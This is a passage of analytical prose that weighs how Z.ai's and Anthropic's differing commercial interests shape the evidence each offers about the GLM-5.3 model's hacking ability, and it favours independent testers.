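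A company's interests matter most when it controls the evidence. Anthropic hasn't released the records behind its distillation accusations, and Z.ai hasn't released its safety evaluation of GLM-5.3. Interests also affect which studies companies pay for. Z.ai counted the flaws its models had found for defenders, while Anthropic measured how well GLM-5.3 could attack. Both results may be accurate but one-sided.

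Z.ai and Anthropic agree about GLM-5.3's hacking ability but disagree about what should follow from it. Their agreement may be misleading, because both had a reason to make the model look powerful. Z.ai wanted customers, and Anthropic wanted governments to require tests. The results described earlier, from testers who sell no competing model, are better evidence.
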